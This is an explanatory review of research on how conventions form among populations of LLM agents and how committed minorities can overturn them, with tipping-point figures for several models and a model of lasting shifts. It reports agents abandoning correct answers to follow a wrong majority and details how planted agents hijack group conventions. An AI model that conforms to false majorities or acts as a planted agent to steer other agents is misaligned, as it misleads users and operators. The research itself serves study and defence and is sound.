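# Can the Conventions That AI Agents Form Be Steered or Hijacked?

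## What is a convention among AI agents, and how does one form?

When many AI agents interact repeatedly, they tend to settle on shared names, habits and ways of working that no person chose for them. These shared patterns are conventions, like driving on the right or greeting with a handshake among people. Most of what researchers know about them comes from small guessing games in the laboratory, though some evidence also comes from agents working on the open internet. This matters because companies now put agents to work in groups, and anyone who learns how may be able to steer a convention that nobody chose, for good or bad purposes.

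A large language model, or LLM, is a program that continues text one fragment at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of human writing, and further training turns it into a system that answers questions, such as ChatGPT. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment and the software draws one of them, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent is a language model set up to act or answer repeatedly, often with a record of earlier events or with tools such as a web browser. A population is a group of AI agents that can see or respond to one another's choices. In most laboratory experiments, its members all run on copies of one model. Such groups are already used in finance, defence, energy, social media and personal assistance, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello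 and colleagues, 2025).

### Conventions, norms and opinions

Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher David Lewis gave in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people do better by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each scores 1 if both go to the same restaurant and 0 otherwise, and neither cares which restaurant it is. Each therefore has to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too.

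For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem. He set five conditions, which driving on the right meets. Everyone keeps right. Everyone expects everyone else to keep right. Drivers have roughly the same preferences about who drives on which side. If all drivers, or all but one, keep right, everyone wants the last driver to keep right too, including that driver. And there is an alternative rule, keeping left, that everyone would prefer to see followed if nearly everyone already followed it. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge: everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. The convention sustains itself because a driver who alone switches sides will crash, and it is arbitrary because keeping left would have worked as well.

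AI agents seldom meet the common-knowledge condition. In the best-known experiment on them, no agent had any information that a group existed. Either such agents have no conventions or the condition is too strict, and several philosophers had already concluded on other grounds that it is too strict. Tyler Burge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a point of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, even though they know of no alternative. A looser definition avoids this kind of objection and fits AI agents: a convention is a shared pattern of behaviour that each member follows because the others do, where a different pattern could also have worked. "Because" is meant causally here, so if the others' behaviour changed, the member's own choice would change too.

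A norm is a pattern that the members of a group enforce. For example, people in a given place stand a certain distance apart when they talk, and anyone who stands much closer can expect a frown or a step back. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks a convention acts against everyone's preferences, including their own, and will meet with reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that a group could in principle keep up a convention for years without anyone enforcing it. Changing a bare convention presumably requires only changing what members expect of one another, while changing a norm also requires someone to outlast the enforcement.

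An opinion on a matter of fact differs from a convention because only one answer is right. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and asked them again below a list of other participants' answers, all giving the same wrong reply. In many cases the model switched to the majority's answer. A whole group could come to agree this way, and an observer might mistake the agreement for a convention, but the group would simply be wrong, since no other answer would have served as well as the true one. The majority's influence is common to both cases, and an agent that follows the majority when choosing between two equally good names may well follow it when choosing between a true answer and a false one.

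### The naming game

The standard model of how a convention starts is the naming game, which Baronchelli, Steels and others put into its usual form in 2006. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each agent keeps a list of words for some object, and every list starts empty. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, one as speaker and one as listener. The speaker picks a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and sends it to the listener. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

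Suppose agent A invents "blip" and passes it to B, which adds it to its list. Next, C invents "dax" and passes it to B, whose list now holds both words. B then speaks to A and randomly picks "blip". A already has that word, so A and B both keep only "blip", while C still has only "dax". In a larger group, the same process has three stages. At first, words accumulate on the lists. Then successful pairings shorten the lists and make them overlap increasingly. Finally, one word spreads quite suddenly to the rest of the group. The number of pairings needed grows as the group size to the power 3/2, so a group four times as large needs about eight times as many.

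Under these rules, an agent deals with one partner at a time and cannot tell how many others use each word, yet the whole group ends up using the same one. This also happens with people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes naming games that Centola and Baronchelli ran with people in 2015, in which conventions emerged although no participant could see the population.

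### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) brought this game to language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in May 2025. They built populations of 24 agents, with every agent in a population running on the same model. They tried four models: Meta's Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet. At each step, the program drew two agents at random, and both simultaneously chose a letter from a pool of ten. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points. If they differed, each lost 50.

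Each agent received only a text prompt containing the rules, the ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, its score, and a record of its last five interactions, with its own choice, its partner's choice and the payoff for each. The software pasted this record into the prompt every time, and the agent had no other memory. The prompt described a 100-round partnership game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asked which letter Player 1 should pick to collect as many points as possible. It did not mention any other players. The partner kept changing, so the record showed five letters from five different agents as five choices by the same Player 2.

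Flint Ashery and colleagues checked that the models could follow the game by quizzing them on the rules, the order of play and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80 per cent. The exception was Llama-2, mainly because it miscounted how often it had played a letter.

Early on, pairs seldom matched. Several letters then stayed about equally common for a while until one displaced the rest, and from then on every agent produced that letter every turn. Three of the four models reached this state by about the fifteenth population round; Llama-2, the oldest, took longer. In the same group's follow-up, Flint and colleagues define a population round as a number of pairings equal to the number of agents, so fifteen rounds among 24 agents come to 360 pairings. By then each agent has had some 30 turns, but any two given agents have met only 1.3 times on average. That is too few meetings for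 partners getting used to each other to explain agreement across the whole group, so the letter must spread through the group.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also varied the set-up, using only Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Populations of up to 200 agents still reached consensus in about as many rounds as the small ones. Populations choosing from all 26 letters also reached consensus, but they settled on "A", which single agents with an empty record already picked far more often than any other letter. This result is weaker evidence because agents with such a strong shared preference have little need to coordinate.

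### From an even start to a lopsided finish

If the letters were interchangeable, each would win about equally often over many runs. But some letters won far more than their share, and the favourites differed from model to model. Individual bias, a preference for some letter that each agent has before it meets any others, partly explains this for the two Llama 3 models, since single agents with no history showed a clear statistical skew over the ten letters. Single agents running on Llama-2 and Claude showed no skew that the test could detect, yet their populations also had favourites. Flint Ashery and colleagues use the term "collective bias" for when a population settles on one option more often than its members' separate choices would suggest.

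To find where the bias came from, the researchers cut the pool to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically detectable lean on the first turn, but over 40 runs per model, M won all 40 with Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, 36 with Llama-2 and 26 with Claude. The Claude result is much less certain, because a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The effect also varied with the pair of names. With Llama-3, "X" beat "Y" and "Alice" beat "Bob" in all 40 runs, but "F" beat "J" in only 24, which could easily happen by chance.

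The paper follows a single Llama-3.1 agent through its first three turns. On the first turn, with no past interactions on record, the agent picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is within the range of chance. On the second turn, it repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. Averaged over the four possible records of that first interaction, M's share was 48.7 per cent, again too close to half to show a preference.

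By the third turn there are eight likely records, which form four mirror-image pairs. Swapping the Qs and Ms in one record of a pair gives the other. An unbiased agent would treat the two alike. The table compares the records in each pair, using figures from Flint Ashery and colleagues.

| What happened on the first two turns | Chance of now picking the partner's latest letter, if it was M | The same chance, if it was Q |
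|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Every row favours M, the top row by a wide margin. An agent that played M against a Q, switched to Q, and then met a partner playing M goes back to M about 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent that played Q against an M, switched to M, and then met a partner playing Q goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time and more often stays on M. Averaged over all eight records, M's share of third-turn choices is 56.3 per cent.

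A bias of that size would hardly matter in an agent working alone, but it compounds in a population. When more agents play M, more pairs match on M, and both partners in a match are almost certain to play M again, so M becomes still more common in the next round. M's win would also have been hard to predict early on. The tiny imbalance on the second turn was towards Q, so a forecast based on it would have been wrong all 40 times.

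The paper offers one clue about why a model would treat two meaningless letters differently. Many suspect that the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an obedient assistant introduces odd preferences, so Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the experiment on the raw version of Llama-3.1. They used two random six-character strings between which the model was close to neutral at the start, but by the second turn one string already had 63 per cent of the choices. This shows that fine-tuning is not needed to produce the effect. Lopsided outcomes also appeared in Llama-3 populations when the researchers rewrote the prompt as a narrative or as bullet points.

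Agents reach a convention because they repeat choices that worked and copy choices that beat their own. The classic naming game shows that this is enough even when agents have no bias. Biases, whether present at the start or acquired along the way, affect which convention they reach. Flint and colleagues later replaced the letters with pairs of socially loaded words and found that interaction could strengthen an existing bias, create one where there was none, or reverse it so that the group settled on the word its members had individually disfavoured. Between "her" and "his", for instance, populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while populations of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 agents settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models started with almost the same preference.

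### Doubts about the result

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, questioned whether the conventions were really emergent. Language models were very likely trained on the literature on coordination games, so an agent that recognises the game could reproduce the published result. To test this, they showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended sticking with whatever had worked, and many predicted convergence. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code reduced each agent's options to the last word that had matched, which they thought made repetition trivial.

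In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the original team, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), asked the models one more question, whether the game was against a single player or a whole population. Every model answered "a single player" every time. That matters because the advice to stick with a letter after a first success is good for two players but bad for 24. Different pairs will settle on different letters, and if each pair then refused to switch, the group would never agree. Trimming the options does not help either, since it entrenches each pair's own letter. For a group to converge, agents have to give up a letter that has worked for them when they start meeting partners who use another.

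The reply seems right about convergence, though it does not show that the models' training text played no part. The habit of repeating and copying could have come from textbooks as plausibly as from anywhere else. Collective bias is harder to explain as recall, because no textbook includes the claim that M beats Q. The source of the copying habit makes little difference to the question of who might control a convention, because the group still settles on one that nobody selected.

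Bin Tareaf provides independent support from a naming game run on twelve open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), again with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. At first, conventions seemed to form with hardly any negotiation, because all the agents saw the ten names in the same order and shared a bias in choosing from that list. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested this way still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters from the start, so their result does not depend on a shared order. Bin Tareaf's study also covered bargaining and cooperation, but convention formation is the only group behaviour it rates as robust.

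A more lasting limitation is that the experiment relied on points. The prompt told agents that they earned 100 for matching and lost 50 for mismatching, and theory had long predicted that such payoffs produce conventions. Anagnou and Salge argue that because the experimenters supplied the incentive, the study shows that language models can sustain a shared pattern when given a reason, but leaves open which patterns they would form for reasons of their own. Outside the laboratory there is often no score. Their example is a purchasing agent that is instructed to get a good deal but may also be inclined to help the supplier's agent. Nobody can predict the habits of a thousand such agents from a payoff table.

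The shared letter is better described as a convention than as a norm. Anagnou and Salge count it as a norm because each agent can make its partner lose points by failing to match. But that penalty fell on both players equally and followed automatically from the scoring, and no agent could single out an offender.

The models are also old. The Claude version in the experiment dates from June 2024, and by late 2026 researchers studying groups of agents had far stronger systems available. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, among others. Naming-game research has been slower to adopt newer models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026) still relies on Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and De Nobili and colleagues used models small enough to run on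 a local machine. A stronger model might work out from its record that its partner keeps changing, as some human players did in the laboratory, and that could speed up agreement or slow it down. The specific percentages for Q and M should not be applied to current systems.

In these populations, a convention arose from chance early pairings and a slight unevenness in how a model responded to its own history. No programmer wrote M into the rules, and no agent tried to promote it. But when Flint Ashery and colleagues later planted agents that always played the other letter, a large enough group of them could overturn a settled convention.

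## How many committed agents does it take to overturn a convention?

A committed agent always promotes the same option, whatever the others do. A settled convention can withstand a few committed agents almost indefinitely, but above a certain share, known as the tipping point or critical mass, the rest of the population switches to their option. People often quote a tipping point of 10 per cent, which comes from a mathematical model, or 25 per cent, which comes from an experiment with people. In tests on language models, it has ranged from zero to 67 per cent.

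### How a stubborn few can move everyone else

Suppose everyone in a large group says "blip". Each ordinary agent remembers the last five words it heard and says whichever was more common. Then a tenth of the group is replaced with committed agents that only ever say "dax". An ordinary agent with random partners now hears "dax" about one time in ten. It will start saying "dax" only if it heard the word in at least three of its last five conversations, and the chance of that is just under 1 per cent. The few agents that switch raise the share of "dax" from 10 to about 11 per cent, where it levels off. Most of them soon hear "blip" again and switch back.

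With a fifth of the group committed, the same agent has about a 6 per cent chance of finding "dax" in the majority of its memory. The converts now matter more because, together with the committed agents, they raise the share of "dax" that everyone hears to about 25 per cent, which makes further conversions more likely. Repeating the calculation, with enough time at each step for memories to refresh, gives 28 per cent, then 31, 34, 38, 42 and 49, and the next step passes half. After that, even a typical memory favours "dax", and the last users of "blip" switch quickly. The committed agents supply only the first 20 percentage points of this rise, and the rest comes from ordinary agents converting one another. The process never runs backwards because nobody can win a committed agent over to "blip".

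Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, put this reasoning into a formula. Let C be the committed share, r the share of "dax" among the words that agents hear, and Φ(r) the probability that an ordinary agent with such a diet of words says "dax". The population is at rest when agents say "dax" exactly as often as they hear it:

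r = C + (1 − C) × Φ(r)

When C is small, three values of r satisfy the equation. One is close to the old convention, and another is complete adoption of "dax". The third lies between them and is unstable, so a population on either side of it moves away, towards the stable value on that side. As C grows, the unstable value moves closer to the one near the old convention. At the tipping point these two values meet and disappear, leaving complete adoption as the only stable state. This is why adding one or two committed agents can turn hardly any change into a complete switch.

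The formula also gives a tipping point for every length of memory. It is about 11 per cent for agents that remember three words, 16.5 per cent for five and 31 per cent for 25, and it approaches 50 per cent as memory grows. A long memory gives an agent an accurate picture of what the group is saying, so a minority seldom looks like a majority. With a memory of one word the tipping point is zero, which means that any number of committed agents will eventually win. Agents with this memory repeat whatever they heard last, so ordinary agents convert one another equally often in both directions, and the only net movement comes from the committed agents.

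### Ten per cent in a model

The 10 per cent figure comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), which used the standard naming game with only two opinions, A and B. An agent's list can hold either or both. Everyone starts with B except the agents committed to A.

An ordinary agent that holds B becomes undecided after hearing A just once, which helps to explain why this model tips so easily. If it hears A again the next time it listens, it gives up B. If it hears B, it goes back to holding only B. For an infinitely large group in which anyone can meet anyone, Xie and colleagues calculated a tipping point of 9.79 per cent. The share of the population that still holds only B falls from about 65 per cent just below that point to zero just above it.

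In a group of limited size, the committed opinion eventually wins even below the tipping point of 9.79 per cent, because a lucky run of encounters will tip the group. But the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in a large group the old convention is practically permanent. Above the tipping point, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so a million agents need roughly twice as long as a thousand.

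Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the team's university, announced the finding in a press release, *Minority Rules* (2011). Two of the researchers later applied it to people's choices. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Boleslaw Szymanski extended it to political views and to the choice between a PC and a Mac. Sameet Sreenivasan suggested that if 10 per cent of a rural African population were committed to using mosquito nets, they "could easily tip over the entire community". These claims go well beyond the paper, which contains no data on people's choices and recommends the model for cases where changing one's mind costs little or happens unconsciously, whereas buying a mosquito net costs money. The paper does remark that the American civil-rights movement took off shortly after the African-American population passed 10 per cent, but a single coincidence does not test a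 threshold.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies even within the naming game. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of this research, it ranges from 10 to 40 per cent when individuals differ in how committed they are.

### Twenty-five per cent among people

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on human groups in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random, showed them a picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw what their partner had typed but not who the partner was.

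Once all the ordinary players, or all but one or two, were using the same name, confederates of the researchers began typing a different one, such as "Mary", and stuck to it until the end. The researchers ran five trials with two groups each, one with fewer than 25 per cent confederates and one with 25 per cent or more. They counted a success when more than half of the ordinary players adopted the new name.

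The five smaller minorities all failed, with an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players in their groups using the new name by the last round. All five larger minorities succeeded, and those of 25 to 27 per cent won over between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players, while one of 31 per cent won over all of them. In one trial, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

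The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent, so the experiment places the tipping point between those figures. Only ten groups were tested, but the result is more convincing because Centola and colleagues had predicted it. In their model, people say whichever name they have heard most often in their recent interactions. Data from an earlier experiment suggested that players based their choices on their last 12 or so interactions, which gives a predicted tipping point of 24.2 per cent. With a memory of about that length, the model also correctly predicted some 80 per cent of the individual choices in the new experiment.

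*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) reports that this model differs from Xie and colleagues' only in the rule by which ordinary agents choose what to say. Changing that rule raises the tipping point from about 10 per cent to about 24 per cent. It rises further, to 40 per cent, when agents remember 100 interactions.

They also gave the agents a preference between names. Each agent multiplied each name's value by how often it had recently heard that name, and picked the name with the higher result. A name worth 2 that an agent heard 40 per cent of the time would score 0.8 and beat a name worth 1 heard 60 per cent of the time, which would score 0.6. When the new name was worth twice as much as the established one, a committed group of less than 10 per cent was enough to overturn the convention. When the established name was worth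 twice as much, a committed minority could still overturn it, but had to be larger. Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25 per cent to be universal, and noted that people's emotional attachment to real customs could add resistance that their game left out.

### From zero to 67 per cent among language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the corresponding test on AI agents, using their two-letter game. They started each population in complete agreement, with every agent's record showing only successful matches on one letter. They then added committed agents that always played the other letter, and counted a flip when 95 per cent of the last 3N pairings matched in a group of N agents, or 72 pairings for a group of 24.

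M is called the strong convention and Q the weak one because populations that started from scratch settled on M more often. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each.

| Model | Agents in the group | To overturn M (strong) | To overturn Q (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
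| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In three of the four models, M was harder to overturn than Q. Claude was the exception, and its populations had also shown the least clear favourite.

Flint Ashery and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the study of dynamical systems. A ball dropped on hilly ground rolls into one valley or another depending on where it lands. The set of landing places that lead to a given valley is that valley's basin of attraction. For a population, the landing place is the combination of all its members' current memories, and the bottom of a valley is complete agreement on one letter. A strong convention has a basin that is wide, so many starting points lead to it, and deep, so a population pushed partway out tends to return. Committed agents push the population out of its basin, and they have less far to push it when the basin is shallow.

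A convention that is steady when undisturbed can be easier to overturn than one that wavers. Left alone, Llama-3 agents that had agreed on M stayed on it, while Llama-3.1 agents wandered a little. But when the researchers added one agent committed to Q, some Llama-3 agents briefly ended up with records full of successful matches on Q, while the Llama-3.1 population kept returning to M. As the table shows, overturning M took committed agents equal to 12.5 per cent of a Llama-3 population and 42 per cent of a Llama-3.1 population.

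The zero in the table is a different kind of result from the other numbers. When every Llama-3.1 agent started with a record full of Q, the population moved to M by itself, because agents occasionally tried M anyway and the model responded unevenly to its own history. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* covers similar cases, such as a Llama 3.1 population that abandoned an initial agreement on "short" in favour of "tall", and treats them as having no convention to overturn. That seems right, because these populations switch without any committed agents.

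At the other extreme, the Llama-2 group needed 16 committed agents out of 24, which is a majority. In Wyse and Foxall's model the tipping point cannot exceed half, because agents repeat what they hear most. With 15 committed agents, an ordinary Llama-2 agent would have met the new letter in about two-thirds of its pairings, yet the group did not flip in the time allowed. The Llama-2 agents must not have been simply following the majority. Perhaps they favoured M whatever their records showed, or made enough stray choices to keep the group below 95 per cent.

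The 2 per cent result also needs care. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran that experiment three times, compared with ten for the other models. The 95 per cent rule is also of little use when there is one committed agent among 48. That agent would be in about 4 per cent of pairings, so about 96 per cent would match even if no other agent changed. The evidence for a flip therefore has to come from the researchers' separate record of how often agents produced the new letter.

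### Can a small minority take over?

The studies behind the familiar percentages measured different things, as the next table shows. The table includes newer results from *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, which simulated 10,000 agents choosing between eleven pairs of words. The agents drew their choices from probabilities that researchers had previously extracted from four models for every possible memory state, rather than querying a live model. The figures are for populations in which any agent can meet any other.

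| Study | Group | Memory | What counted as a flip | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Infinite, in theory | One or two opinions | Everyone adopts the new opinion | 9.8% |
| Centola and colleagues | 20 to 30 people | About 12 interactions, estimated | Over half of ordinary players adopt the new name | Between 21% and 25% |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues, Llama-3 | 48 agents | 3 interactions | 95% of recent pairings match | 2% and 12.5% |
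| Flint Ashery and colleagues, other models | 24 agents | 5 interactions | 95% of recent pairings match within 30 rounds | 0 to 67% |
| *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* | 10,000 simulated agents | 5 interactions | The population flips in at least half of runs | Medians from 0.2% to 43.5% |

Some of these numbers are hard to compare because the Llama-3 agents remembered three interactions and the others five. For agents that simply follow the majority, cutting memory from five interactions to three would lower the tipping point from about 16.5 to 11 per cent, so Llama-3's low figures may partly reflect its shorter memory. Measuring how much would require repeating the test with equal memory lengths.

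When Wyse and Foxall simulated too few agents, minorities smaller than their formula's threshold overturned conventions, because chance has more influence in a small group. Stopping the simulations too early had the opposite effect and made the threshold look too high, because minorities that were large enough to win had not yet done so. Most of Flint Ashery and colleagues' tests combined a small group with a limit of 30 rounds, or about 60 turns per agent. Small groups also make estimates of the threshold less precise, since each agent in a group of 24 makes up about four percent of the group.

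A time limit can even create a threshold where there would otherwise be none. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that copy the majority of their neighbours, together with committed agents that move from place to place. In many of their set-ups the committed agents always won if the simulation ran long enough, so the researchers measured how long it took. If a committed minority of 12 per cent fails in such a population, that means only that it had not won by the time the run ended. The simulated agents were not language models, and it is unclear how often the same would happen with real AI agents.

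Researchers also count the committed share differently. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) divide the number of committed agents by the number of ordinary ones, so 35 committed agents beside 50 ordinary ones count as 70 per cent, although they are 41 per cent of the whole group. They likewise found that tipping depends on both the model and the pair of options.

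The thresholds differ between models even when the method is the same. In the simulations with 10,000 agents, which all used one procedure, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the stronger convention (the word that usually won from a fresh start) was 17 per cent for GPT-4o, 24 for Llama 3.1, 29 for Phi-4 and 43.5 for QwQ-32B. For the weaker convention, the medians ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 26 per cent for Phi-4. The stronger convention was harder to displace in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, and the two tied in four. In the other six it was easier to displace, so the convention that is more likely to form is apparently not always the harder one to overturn.

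The popular claim that a small minority can take over is true of some conventions and false of others. Of the seven tipping points above zero that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured, six were below half of the group, but only one was below 10 per cent, and that one is based on three runs. Their committed agents also had advantages that a real faction might lack, since they all pushed the same alternative, they never wavered, and every ordinary agent was equally likely to meet them. Which convention is being replaced can matter more than the number of committed agents. In a group of 24 Llama-3.1 agents, it took ten committed agents to replace M with Q, but Q gave way to M without any.

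## When does a temporary push change a population for good?

In the tests described so far, the committed agents stayed until the end. If they leave, some populations go back to their old convention and others keep the new one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues produced both outcomes in a May 2026 study. A group of 50 AI agents kept the position that 35 committed agents had promoted, even after all 35 had left. On a different question, 225 committed agents won over a group of 50, but the group returned to its old position after they left.

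The first population was bistable, meaning it had two self-sustaining states and which one it was in depended on its history. The second had only one such state. The number of states depends on how strongly the agents follow a majority and how strongly they favor one option to begin with.

### Agents that see everyone and remember nothing

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues had agents respond to the whole group instead of playing in pairs. At each step, their software picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions. They prompted the agent to reply with the opinion it wanted to support, and the software added its answer to the list before the next agent's turn. The agents were listed under random codes, and both the codes and the order changed at every step, so no agent could build up a reputation.

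The researchers tested nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, four Qwen models from Alibaba, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Each model chose one opinion from each of 100 pairs. Most pairs were political or social, such as gun control versus gun rights, but a few were trivial, such as cats versus dogs.

The agents tended to follow the majority even though nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. This partly answers Anagnou and Salge's objection to the letter game.

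The agents also had no memory, and the list left out their own previous choice, so an agent's earlier position could not directly influence its next one. A fresh copy of the model would have behaved just like the agent it replaced. The population's only record of its past was the list of current positions, so replacing the agents one at a time would not have brought the population back from a bad position.

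### Conformity strength and individual bias

Because only the list changed from one query to the next, the researchers could describe an agent completely by how often it chose option A for each possible split of the group. For all nine models, a single S-shaped curve fitted the answers:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P(m) is the probability that the agent chooses A. The lean of the group, m, is the number of agents holding A minus the number holding B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to +1, when everyone holds A. If 40 of 50 agents hold A, m is (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that also runs from −1 to +1.

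The conformity strength, β, sets how steep the curve is. When β is zero, the agent ignores the group and chooses either option with equal probability. Near the middle of the curve, each extra percentage point of support for A raises the agent's chance of choosing A by about β percentage points. The individual bias, h, moves the curve sideways, favouring A when h is positive and B when it is negative. With h at −0.1, for example, the agent is equally likely to choose either option when 55 per cent of the group holds A. Each model has its own β and h for each pair of opinions.

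The next table shows what the formula gives when β is 2, an illustrative value that does not describe any particular model.

| Share of the group holding A | Chance of choosing A with no bias (h = 0) | Chance of choosing A with a bias against it (h = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 25% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 88% | 83% |
| 100% | 98% | 97% |

The formula comes from the physics of magnets. *Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) describes a block of material as a large number of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. Each one tends to line up with the average of all the others, heat disturbs them at random, and an outside magnetic field can favour one direction. In the AI version, A and B replace up and down, a higher β corresponds to a lower temperature, and h corresponds to the outside field. Below a critical temperature, the block stays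 magnetised in the direction of the outside field even after that field is gone, as an iron bar does after spending time next to a strong magnet.

Language models are physically nothing like iron, so the case for the formula rests on how well it fits. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, first tried it without a bias term on ten models that had no reason to prefer either option, and it fitted all of them except GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2026 study added a bias term, h, to cover questions on which models do have a preference. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, independently used the same family of equations for AI agents that debate a question over several rounds. In one of Okawa's tests, ten agents built share portfolios, and a modest initial preference for American companies could become a consensus within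 a round or two.

### One resting state or two

A population is at rest when its agents' new choices reproduce the lean they are responding to. If each agent chooses A with probability P, the lean of the new choices is 2P − 1, which gives

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

This is Wyse and Foxall's equation from the previous section, with no committed agents and with the measured curve in place of their function Φ.

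Plotted on a graph, the right-hand side is an S-curve, and the population is at rest wherever the curve crosses the diagonal. The curve's slope is never more than β, so when β is 1 or less, the curve never climbs faster than the diagonal and can cross it only once. The population then has one resting state and returns to it from any starting point.

When β is above 1 and there is no bias, the curve crosses the diagonal three times. A small majority for either A or B then produces a slightly larger one, and so on until nearly everyone agrees, so near-unanimity on A and near-unanimity on B are both stable. The crossing between them is unstable, like the middle value in Wyse and Foxall's model, and a population on either side of it moves toward the stable state on that side.

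Bias slides the S-curve sideways and brings the watershed closer to the stable state of the disfavoured option. With enough bias, the two meet and vanish, and only the favoured option can then sustain itself. At the moment they meet, the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope there is exactly 1. The slope at a resting point is β(1 − m²), and setting this to 1 gives a lean of √(1 − 1/β) in either direction. Putting that value back into the equation gives the largest bias that still leaves two stable states. A population is bistable if β is above 1 and

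|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here |h| is the size of the bias regardless of its direction, and artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the boundary is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. It is about 0.14 when β is 1.5 and 0.43 when β is 3.

With β = 2 again and a bias of 0.1 against A, the population is inside the boundary and has two stable states, one with about 1 per cent of agents holding A and the other with about 96 per cent. The threshold between them is 60 per cent. If anything brings A above that, the agents' conformity will raise it to about 96 per cent and keep it there, even though every agent leans towards B.

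Kochmański and colleagues leave the second state, in which a magnet points against the field, out of their account because a magnet in true equilibrium points with the field. Physicists call this opposing state metastable, meaning that it lasts until a chance fluctuation carries the system across the boundary between the two states. With AI agents, this state matters most because a temporary push can leave them in it. The expected wait for such a fluctuation grows exponentially with the number of agents, much like the waits in Xie and colleagues' naming game. A change "for good" therefore means one that will probably outlast any practical use of the population, though a very small group, or one close to the boundary, could still slip back by chance.

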